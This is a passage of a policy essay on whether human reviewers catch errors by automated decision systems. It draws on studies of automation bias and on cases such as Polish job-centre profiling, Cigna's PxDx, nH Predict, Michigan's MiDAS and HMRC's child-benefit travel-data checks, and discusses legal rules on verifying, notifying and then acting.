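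For a time the software retrieved some records incorrectly and showed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases with a mandatory label, compared with 57 percent of those labelled by mistake. They were much better at spotting errors when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Their choices look sound, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

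De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The workers could still hear the call and open the original records, which were often correct when the score was not. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool also showed a score with no explanation, which may have led them to check the records. A worker hired after the launch might not have the same habits.

The results are less reassuring for people facing an adverse decision. A score that is too high can lead to an investigation of a family or a fraud inquiry into a benefit claimant. Workers showed little sign of noticing these errors except at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. What the caller said will have justified some of those investigations. The study also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the model would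 have produced without the fault, so the results don't show whether workers would notice an error in the model itself.

### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to divide unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of information. The group determined what help a person could apply for. About 30 percent went into the third group, which included many people with disabilities or addictions and in practice was offered very little help.

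Clerks could change the result, but early figures show they did so in just under one case in 100. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they mostly lacked time to consider the decision and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned it. If the software was wrong in 10 percent of cases, the clerks fixed at most a tenth of its errors, even if every override was a correction.

Job centre staff did not necessarily trust the software. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of it but reluctant to overrule it openly, and that some worked around it instead. For instance, a clerk who knows the scoring can record an answer that puts a person in the group the clerk thinks is right. The records will then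 show that the clerk agreed with the computer. Such workarounds may have helped some people, but only those whose clerk was willing and knew how, and they hid the system's faults from the ministry.

The clerks' overrides played no part in the government's decision to abolish the profiling by December 2019. The decision followed criticism from auditors and a ruling by the constitutional court, which objected that the government, not parliament, had chosen what data the tool used.

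### Overseers with preferences of their own

The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each of them saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

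One group decided without recommendations. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both of these groups which kind of model they had, and the two groups followed the recommendations equally often.

Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. Even with the fair model, Germans preferred Germans and Italians preferred Italians. Participants' own preferences had about as much influence with either model as without one.

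Participants often rejected the model's advice. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. But they were no more likely to reject the advice when the model discriminated. In interviews, some said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A real loan officer might take more care than someone choosing between two profiles for a few euros, but would also be under more pressure from the employer.

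### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

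Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with the planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Participants were less accurate with wrong advice than they were unaided.

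Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced. A hospital would soon stop using a system that was wrong in 30 percent of cases, but doctors would face the same problem with a system they had come to trust if it then failed on an unusual group of patients.

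*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists' accuracy got worse after they saw the AI's answer in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 percent. This rate is low mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 of the observations. In 12 of those 120, or 10 percent, a pathologist adopted the wrong answer and did harm by the study's strict definition. The AI's low error rate is good for patients, but it makes the overall figure a weaker measure of how well pathologists catch mistakes.

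### Human and AI performance together

The newest and largest summary of such experiments, which appeared in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores normally vary). In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

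The first figure is the one a hospital needs when deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool. An agency that already has the software and wants to know whether adding a reviewer improves the decisions needs a comparison with the software alone. Few experiments make that comparison, but the second figure comes close and is discouraging.

Whether human review helps depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in an earlier analysis by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI, adding AI helped when the person was better (+0.46), while adding a person hurt when the AI was better (−0.54). This fits the formula, since a reviewer who is weaker than the AI has more correct decisions to overturn by mistake and is less able to tell which ones are correct.

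These averages are only a rough guide for any one agency, because the experiments differed greatly and the new analysis left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which make many of the decisions in credit and welfare. AI agents carried out the new analysis, with only limited checks by the researchers. But the older analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies, found the same pattern.

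In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, then saw the software's answer with its sources and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

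The doctors clearly gained from the advice. But the study's counts imply that the software alone was right in 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5 percent. As reviewers of the software, the doctors corrected 34 percent of its errors but gave a wrong answer in 10 percent of the cases it had got right, mostly by keeping their own first answer. Their review therefore raised the error rate from 12.5 percent to 17.4 percent. Exam questions give software an advantage, because everything needed for the answer is on the page, whereas a doctor with a real patient can look at the skin and ask questions. A benefit official who has time can similarly phone the claimant.

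### Seconds per case at Cigna

Reviewers often lack the time to check decisions properly. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, software that the American health insurer Cigna used to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments it considered appropriate for that diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could sign off refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

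At 1.2 seconds a claim, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours. Nobody can compare a claim with a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so *c* must have been close to zero for errors that could be found only by checking the patient's file. A doctor signed every refusal, so the process would have satisfied a law that required only a doctor's signature.

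Cigna said the report was misleading. It described PxDx as simple code-matching software, with no AI, which it used on cheap, routine procedures to pay doctors faster. The review took place after treatment, so the company argued that it did not deny anyone care. This is a fair point about patients' health, although some patients could still receive a bill. Cigna's response does not address the complaint that the doctors were not reviewing anything.

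Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case go ahead. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling did not decide whether Cigna had wrongly refused anyone.

### The alleged targets around nH Predict

A reviewer with plenty of time can still be unable to disagree with an automated decision. The program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital, by comparing them with past patients. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used it for older people in private Medicare plans.

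In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, citing documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted length, and later within 1 percent. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the report is right, a case manager who thought a patient needed another week could not have said so without missing the target. Both *c* and *f* would then be near zero, and review would leave the program's errors uncorrected.

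UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that the decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth the same month. Their complaint alleges that the program has a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. As with other appeals, the share that succeed is a poor guide to the error rate for all refusals. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims and allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, to proceed. The ruling did not decide how accurate the program was or whether the targets existed.

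A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The figures, which come from the insurer's own data, do not show how much of the rise was due to nH Predict or how many of the refusals were wrong.

### Judging before seeing the output

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, and counts it among the more promising ideas. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer randomised trial that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both orders improved diagnoses compared with ordinary reference sources, so the order may matter less than hoped.

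Writing down their own answer first does not reliably stop reviewers from accepting a wrong answer from software. All the doctors in the dermatology study did this. When they had been right and the software was wrong, they kept their own answer 92 percent of the time if none of the software's sources seemed to support its answer, but only 34.8 percent of the time (8 of 23 cases) if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder, but the results suggest that a plausible explanation can undo the benefit of thinking first.

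The evidence is mixed on the popular idea that systems should give reviewers explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but Green reviews studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Both can be true, because explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right, and in most experiments the answer is usually right. For an official who has to catch rare wrong refusals, the claimant's payslips are more useful than a justification of the refusal.

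Having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's output takes as much work as deciding without the software, so an agency could do this for a random share of cases. It could, for example, hide the output in 200 cases a month, mixing in approvals so that reviewers cannot guess the result. The agency could then compare those decisions with ones made in the usual way to see how much the software influences its staff.

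### Planted errors and caseload limits

An agency can estimate *c* by testing reviewers with planted errors, just as it can test auditors. Airport security has tested screeners this way for decades, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted errors also keep reviewers used to finding something, which helps because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

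If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between a quarter and a half, which is precise enough to tell a working safeguard from a formality. The agency also needs to plant correct decisions to measure *f*, since reviewers who suspect a test may start overturning everything. It must stop any planted refusal from reaching a real person. No comparable trial has shown that planting errors makes benefit officials or insurance doctors more accurate, so for now the main reason to do it in those jobs is to measure how accurate they are.

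Caseload limits address the most obvious failure, which is that reviewers have too little time to read each file. A regulator could set a maximum number of refusals per reviewer per day and check it against computer logs that record when someone opens a file. Reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else, but a time as short as 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read it. The regulator would also have to ban targets for agreeing with the system. Otherwise, reviewers will have more time for each file but still be under pressure to agree.

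Giving reviewers more time has limited benefit. The doctors in Pakistan had training and more than 12 minutes per case, and the planted errors still misled them. Helping reviewers direct their attention may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 doctors and three planted errors in six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light's reliability depends on the models that produce the ratings, and it would be least useful for an error that all of them share.

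### Tracking overrides

Override rates are easy to collect, and a rate near zero is a warning sign, as it was in Poland. But the rate equals *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, so it counts both the errors reviewers correct and the new ones they introduce. In the opening example, reviewers override 8.5 percent of outputs and introduce more errors than they correct. Reviewers who caught 85 percent of the errors and introduced none would have the same override rate.

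To tell the two apart, someone has to redo random samples of both the cases reviewers changed and the cases they left alone. The agency should also compare overrides between groups of claimants, since the Commission's experiment showed that people's own preferences influence their decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Participants had complained that they never learned whether the decisions they made in their jobs turned out well.

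Requiring staff to override a fixed share of outputs would be a mistake. Staff who have to override 5 percent will do so even when the outputs are right, and if the system is good, most of those changes will be wrong. Green adds that a system that needs frequent overrides to be safe should be repaired or dropped.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

The formula suggests putting reviewers where the errors are. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. It is confident about 8,000 of them, of which 160 are wrong, and unsure about the other 2,000, of which 840 are wrong. With the same reviewers as before, who correct 40 percent of errors and spoil 5 percent of right decisions, the results are:

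| | Cases reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review of every case | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| Review of uncertain cases only | 2,000 | 722 |

The reviewers are no more skilled in the third row than in the second, but they have far fewer correct decisions to overturn by mistake. They also have five times as long for each case, which should improve *c*. But the cases that confuse the software may also confuse people, which would reduce the gain.

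There is some evidence for dividing work between people and software. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a method for dividing medical diagnoses between software and doctors that was more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI split the work, for example by taking different parts of a task, but they warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

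Sending only uncertain cases to reviewers works only if the software can identify the decisions it is likely to get wrong. Robodebt's averaging produced a definite figure for every fortnight, and the American health score gave equally definite results for the sick Black patients it ranked too low. No reviewer would have seen those cases under this scheme. An agency would therefore also have to send reviewers a random sample of the high-confidence decisions, along with the original evidence. For refusals that could make someone lose their home or treatment, the agency may still want a person to read every file, in which case it should expect to pay for the reading time.

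## Rules on the order of steps: check, notify, then act

If a reviewer corrects a wrongly stopped payment only after the rent is due, it is too late to prevent much of the harm. Some laws therefore set the order of steps an agency must follow before taking away something a person already has. The agency checks the information that made it suspicious, tells the person what it found, waits for a reply, decides, and only then stops the payment. If the person challenges the decision in time, payment may continue until someone rules on the challenge.

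The 1996 order-handling rules for Nasdaq had a similar purpose, since dealers left to handle customers' orders as they liked would delay or hide them for their own profit. A benefit agency also gains if it stops paying first and investigates later, because it keeps the money in the meantime and leaves most of the work to the claimant. A rule on sequence is also easy to inspect, because anyone with the records can compare the date of the notice letter with the date the payment stopped.

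The comparison is weaker on speed. Investors generally wanted dealers to act at once, so the rules allowed dealers only seconds. Welfare needs a minimum wait before an adverse decision takes effect, because a claimant facing a cut needs time. Health insurance needs a maximum wait for a decision, since a patient may be waiting for a scan.

### Goldberg v. Kelly

The best-known American ruling on the order of these steps is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1970. When a New York City caseworker doubted that a recipient still qualified for welfare, the caseworker discussed it with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the city sent a letter with its reasons and seven days' notice. The recipient could send a written statement to a more senior official, but could appear in person and question witnesses only at a hearing after the payments had stopped.

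The Court held that the hearing had to come first. People who qualify for welfare may have nothing else to live on, and someone who must spend the day finding food will struggle to challenge the welfare office. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question opposing witnesses, and a decision from an impartial person who explains it. They may bring a lawyer, but the city does not have to provide one.

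The majority accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, and that it would recover little of the money. In his dissent, Justice Hugo Black predicted that agencies would protect themselves by investigating applicants for longer before the first payment. This objection is serious because the ruling protects people who already receive benefits but does little for those still applying.

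In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require a hearing before Social Security disability benefits are stopped. It weighed what the person stands to lose, how likely a wrong decision is and how far another step would reduce that risk, and what the step would cost the government. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, and the decision usually relies on medical reports, so the Court held that a chance to see the evidence and reply in writing was enough before payment stopped. Under this test, an automated system's error rate directly affects which steps the agency owes people.

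### Verification before action

When software finds that a benefit claimant shares a name and birth date with the holder of a large bank account, they may be two different people. They may also be one person who holds the account for a parent. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 tells American agencies what to do with such matches when they involve federal records. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 552a*, an agency may not "suspend, terminate, reduce, or make a final denial" of federal benefits because of a match until it has:

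- independently verified the information;
- sent the person a notice of its findings and of their right to contest them;
- waited for the programme's reply period to end, or for 30 days if the programme has none.

To verify a match about income or savings, the agency has to establish the amount, whether the person could actually use the money, and when they had it. Robodebt's averaging would have failed the last requirement because it did not show when people had earned their pay.

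A panel of senior officials in the agency can waive verification if the match shows only who receives a benefit from another agency and how much, and if the data are highly reliable. An agency can also act sooner if waiting might endanger public health or safety. The Act has no general exception for suspected fraud.

The Act also requires the agency that supplies the records to stop doing so if it has reason to believe that the other agency is skipping verification or notice. Their agreement lasts at most 18 months unless renewed, and Congress must be told in advance about any significant change to the matching programme. But the Act doesn't cover a state that compares its own records with employers' reports, and the 30 days start when the agency sends the notice, even if the recipient hasn't read it.

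Under American credit law, an employer who wants to reject someone because of a credit report must first give them a copy, so that they have a chance to point out mistakes. A lender can refuse an applicant first and tell them afterwards. Extending the employers' rule to loans would delay some refusals by a few days, which seems a small drawback when the report may describe somebody else.

### Continued cover in Medicaid

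Medicaid's rules apply most of the *Goldberg* sequence to health cover. A state must normally send notice at least ten days before it ends or reduces someone's cover. The notice must give the reasons, the regulation behind them, and instructions for requesting a hearing. If the person requests a hearing before the cut takes effect, the state must generally continue the cover until it decides the case. It should ordinarily decide within 90 days.

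Suppose the disputed care costs $600 a month and the hearing takes three months. If the patient wins, they have missed no treatment. If they lose, the state has spent $1,800 that it did not owe and may try to recover it from the patient. The risk of having to repay the money probably deters some people with good cases from asking for continued cover.

The ten-day notice is also short. If the letter takes four days to arrive, the patient has six left to secure continued cover, although they may have up to 90 days to request the hearing itself. A person who replies on day 30 can still win but may go without care until the decision. The state can cut the notice to five days if it has facts that point to probable fraud and has, where possible, verified them through other sources. It can also stop the cover before the final decision if the hearing shows that the only dispute is about law or policy.

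An agency can follow the steps in the right order and still make wrong decisions if it applies the wrong test. In the 2023 Medicaid renewals, families received forms and deadlines, but many states' software checked the income of the whole household instead of each child's eligibility.

### Time limits on prior approval

A patient who asks for a new treatment has no existing cover for it that can continue while the insurer decides, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal. Since January 2026, a federal rule has given private Medicare plans and Medicaid programmes seven calendar days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. Private Medicare plans previously had 14 days for standard requests. Insurers can still take up to 14 more days in some cases, for example to obtain missing medical records. The rule does not cover drugs, and employers' health plans remain under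 an older limit of 15 days for standard requests.

The effect of a deadline depends on what happens when the insurer misses it. In private Medicare plans, a missed deadline counts as a refusal, which at least allows the patient to appeal. Under a 2022 Michigan law, a missed deadline by a state-regulated insurer counts as approval. Michigan's rule places the consequences of delay on the insurer, which can prevent it. However, an insurer short of staff can meet either deadline by refusing requests that nobody has read, as Cigna's doctors were able to do at 1.2 seconds a claim. A time limit therefore works properly only if the insurer must also review each request properly.

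Employers' plans have a stronger duty when they cut short a course of treatment they have already approved. They must tell the patient early enough for the patient to appeal and get an answer before the treatment ends. This comes close to the rule in *Goldberg*, but a plan can largely avoid it by approving care a few days at a time, because letting a short approval expire does not count as cutting treatment short.

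### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan introduced its $47 million unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, in October 2013. According to Gilman, the state's unemployment agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how the system handled suspected fraud. The court took the claimants' allegations as true because it was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue.

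MiDAS compared claimants' statements with records from employers and government agencies, going back six years before its launch. It flagged discrepancies without checking whether the employer had made the mistake. It also spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay, so people who truthfully reported no pay for part of a quarter appeared to be hiding income.

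The system then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain what had raised the suspicion. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the answers was "I needed the money". The questionnaire went to the person's online account, which many people had stopped using years earlier, and the agency did not email, write or phone to tell them it was there.

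If the person did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, MiDAS automatically found that they had committed fraud. Their benefits stopped at once. They also had to repay the disputed benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, so someone with $5,000 in disputed benefits owed $25,000 before interest. They had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding only after the deadline. The agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered. Meanwhile, it took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

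Michigan's rules provided for a notice, a reply period and a right of appeal, but nobody verified the discrepancy, the notice often reached no one, and the system treated a failure to reply as proof of intent. The penalties collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year, which must have looked like success to anyone who did not check the cases.

The 93 percent error rate comes from a review of about 22,000 of these findings. The court attributes the review to the state's auditor general, while Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) calls it only an initial state review. A wider review in 2017 covered nearly 63,000 cases. It found no fraud in 85 percent of the cases the computer had decided alone and 44 percent of those in which staff had played some part. Some of these people may have been overpaid through an honest mistake, but the 44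 percent figure suggests that adding staff is a poor substitute for verifying the facts.

### The MiDAS court cases

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In 2017, it settled one lawsuit by agreeing to have a person review every accusation, and the state legislature required human involvement the same year. The state also refunded $20.8 million.

Claimants had much less success against the officials responsible. The 2019 ruling let them pursue their claim that the agency had taken their property without proper notice. But in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for the agency's supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. Two of the companies that had worked on MiDAS settled for a total of $180,000.

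The claim against the state itself went further. In December 2014, Michigan's unemployment agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and told him to pay $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before it had dealt with his protest. In September it declared the accusation void and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people in his position could seek damages from the state. Two of the dissenting justices thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an existing test for awarding damages, and thought this case did not meet it.

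A $20 million settlement followed in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, an average of nearly $6,700 each, although MiDAS had wrongly accused around 40,000 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). An earlier ruling had allowed claims only from people who sued within six months of first losing money. The settlement therefore left out anyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). Many of those people had learned of the accusation late because the agency had never properly told them.

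Another lawsuit concerned people who had to repay benefits before the agency had resolved their appeals. It led to a $55 million settlement, which was still awaiting final approval in April 2025. The agency would have avoided this lawsuit if it had resolved the appeals before requiring repayment.

### Child benefit and travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examines how HMRC tried to find these parents by comparing claims with travel records from the Home Office, the department responsible for immigration.

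In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office looked for parents who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the airline data recorded plans to travel as well as actual journeys, so experienced staff first checked pay records for signs that the parent was still working in Britain. This removed 527 of 4,183 cases. HMRC then stopped payments to the other 3,656 and asked for evidence, and 61 percent of them proved ineligible.

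When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the initial check of pay records. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it thought the check too complicated for temporary workers. Operational staff made the change at a workshop, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. HMRC had no duty to tell the board that had approved the data sharing about the change, whereas the American Act requires advance notice of significant changes to a matching programme.

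By October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 families. The records did not cover the land border, so parents who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin appeared never to have come home. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. In some cases the child had been born after the parent supposedly emigrated.

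By April 2026, HMRC had found 38 percent of the families ineligible and had cleared 59 percent, with the rest undecided. Both figures are uncertain. After the problems emerged, HMRC let parents confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, so it probably cleared some who did not. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

HMRC brought back a simpler version of the missing check in late October, trained the temporary staff to use it, and restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It could therefore have cleared more than a fifth of the families from its own records before sending them a letter.

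HMRC says staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. But they considered only the payments that the computer match flagged, and a person who sees only that match can do little to correct it. HMRC changed the procedure when it restarted the scheme in March 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel records | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
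| Check of pay records | Before the first letter | After payment had stopped | Before the first letter |
| Payment stops | With the first letter | With the first letter | After a month without a reply |
| Initial form | 5 pages | 14 pages for travel to most of Europe, 7 for elsewhere | 6 pages |

Parents now have another month after a suspension to send evidence before HMRC decides. HMRC also began with only 50 new cases a week, compared with as many as 5,240 in the autumn of 2025, and had a separate team check how each one was handled.

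The National Audit Office found that HMRC could not say how long families had waited on average to get their payments back. HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It cited the low number of complaints as reassuring, but this is weak evidence, because thousands of people were busy trying to restore their payments and had already made more than 22,500 calls.

### Suspensions that are not called decisions

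In January 2024 Neil Couling, a senior official at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), told members of parliament that the department no longer automatically suspended every Universal Credit case its fraud detection software flagged. According to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*, he said the department had changed its approach after feedback from claimants and elected representatives.

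The department said that a member of staff had always made the final decision on fraud or error. But the suspension may harm a claimant with no other income long before that decision. Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K told Big Issue that suspensions by the department's review team can last for months while people send in evidence. Claimants cannot formally challenge them, because a suspension is not a decision to close the claim. The American Act of 1988, by contrast, includes suspension among the actions that must wait for verification and notice.

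New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) asked people for information before it suspended their payments, but it could not read the replies fast enough. In March 2026 it began annual checks that will cover about 330,000 people. Those who do not reply in time lose their payments. The ministry had expected about a third of respondents to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80 percent did, and each change took staff longer to process. Some email alerts about new letters also failed to go out as intended.

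MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that the ministry suspended the main benefit of 2,460 people because of the backlog, with average arrears of NZ$390. Another 11,990 people lost supplementary payments, such as help with housing costs, with average arrears of NZ$140. Together, these amount to about one suspension for every ten reviews, although some suspensions ended before the next payment was due. The ministry has since paid the arrears and apologised to people who "did all the right things".

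In a separate mistake, the ministry suspended winter energy payments to 16,270 pensioners and veterans because the new law lacked a clause excluding those payments from the checks. Waatea News' *MSD knew within two days* reports that a staff member raised the problem on 30 April, two days after the payments began, but senior leaders did not learn its full extent until 13 August.

The software could have dealt with the backlog simply by treating an unread reply as a reply and continuing the payment until someone opened it. The ministry would then have borne the cost of its own delay. This would matter more under New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, which would extend the checks to further benefits and continue to use automated decisions for parts of the process.

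### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a reply means paying some people who are not entitled to the money. Suppose an agency suspects *n* ineligible and *m* eligible people, each of whom receives *b* a week, and needs *T* weeks to check them. If it would later recover a share *r* of the undue payments, then stopping payment first saves:

*n* × *b* × *T* × (1 − *r*)

The eligible people get their money back eventually, but the delay can still lead to debts, missed meals or eviction. If each pound withheld does *h* pounds' worth of harm, stopping first costs them:

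*m* × *b* × *T* × *h*

Paying during the check is therefore better whenever *h* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *n*/*m*. The length of the check cancels out of the comparison, but *h* tends to rise with time, because many families can cope without a payment for a week but far fewer can for two months.

HMRC's figures can be used to estimate the cost of continuing payments during checks and the cost to families of stopping them first. A family with the average number of children receives about £40 a week at 2026–27 rates, or roughly £170 a month. One more month of payments to the 9,010 families HMRC found ineligible would have cost about £1.5 million. Stopping payments to the 14,156 families it later cleared withheld about £2.4 million a month.

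If HMRC could recover none of the undue payments, waiting was better as long as each pound withheld did at least 64p of harm. If it could recover half, the threshold was 32p. A family with savings would suffer less harm than that, while one that missed a rent payment could suffer much more. Child benefit goes to both kinds of family, so this calculation alone does not show whether waiting was better.

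Stopping payments first became much harder to defend once HMRC dropped the check of pay records. In the pilot, which included the check, HMRC stopped payments to 2,245 ineligible families and 1,411 eligible ones. Assuming overpayments could not be recovered, the policy would break even if each pound withheld from an eligible family did £1.59 of harm, so HMRC had a respectable case for stopping payments at once. Removing the check changed these figures, but HMRC kept the same policy.

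Giving families a month to reply while their payments continued would have spared thousands of eligible families an interruption and preserved nearly all the savings. HMRC estimated that the first rollout would save £60 million, mostly by ending payments that would otherwise have continued for a long time. An extra month of payments would have cost less than 3 percent of that.

### When acting first is justified

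The case for acting first is much stronger against organised theft. Gilman cites an official estimate that criminals stole between $100 billion and $135 billion of American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of the total paid. They used stolen identities and software that filed claims in several states at once. A thief who receives a warning letter will empty the account, and the agency will probably never recover the money.

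Suppose an agency finds 1,000 claims in different names that all pay into the same five bank accounts, and 990 of them are false. If the agency can't recover money it has paid out, waiting to stop the payments is worthwhile only if each pound withheld from the ten genuine claimants does more than £99 of harm. The agency should stop the payments and give those ten people a way to prove their identity within a day or two.

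Child benefit had almost none of these features. HMRC had known most of the families for years, the payments were small, and HMRC could pursue families for overpayments. The travel records were also much weaker evidence than hundreds of strangers sharing a bank account. Acting first was even harder to justify with MiDAS, because many of its accusations concerned benefits that people had stopped receiving years earlier, so in those cases there were no current payments to stop.

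An exception for fraud is easy to abuse, because an agency can call any discrepancy fraud, as Michigan did. Medicaid's rule is a better model because it shortens the notice period only when the state has facts that point to probable fraud and has tried to verify them. A legislature could also require a payment to restart automatically if the agency stops it before hearing from the person and does not decide the case within ten days.

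## Reasons, appeals and repairing past decisions

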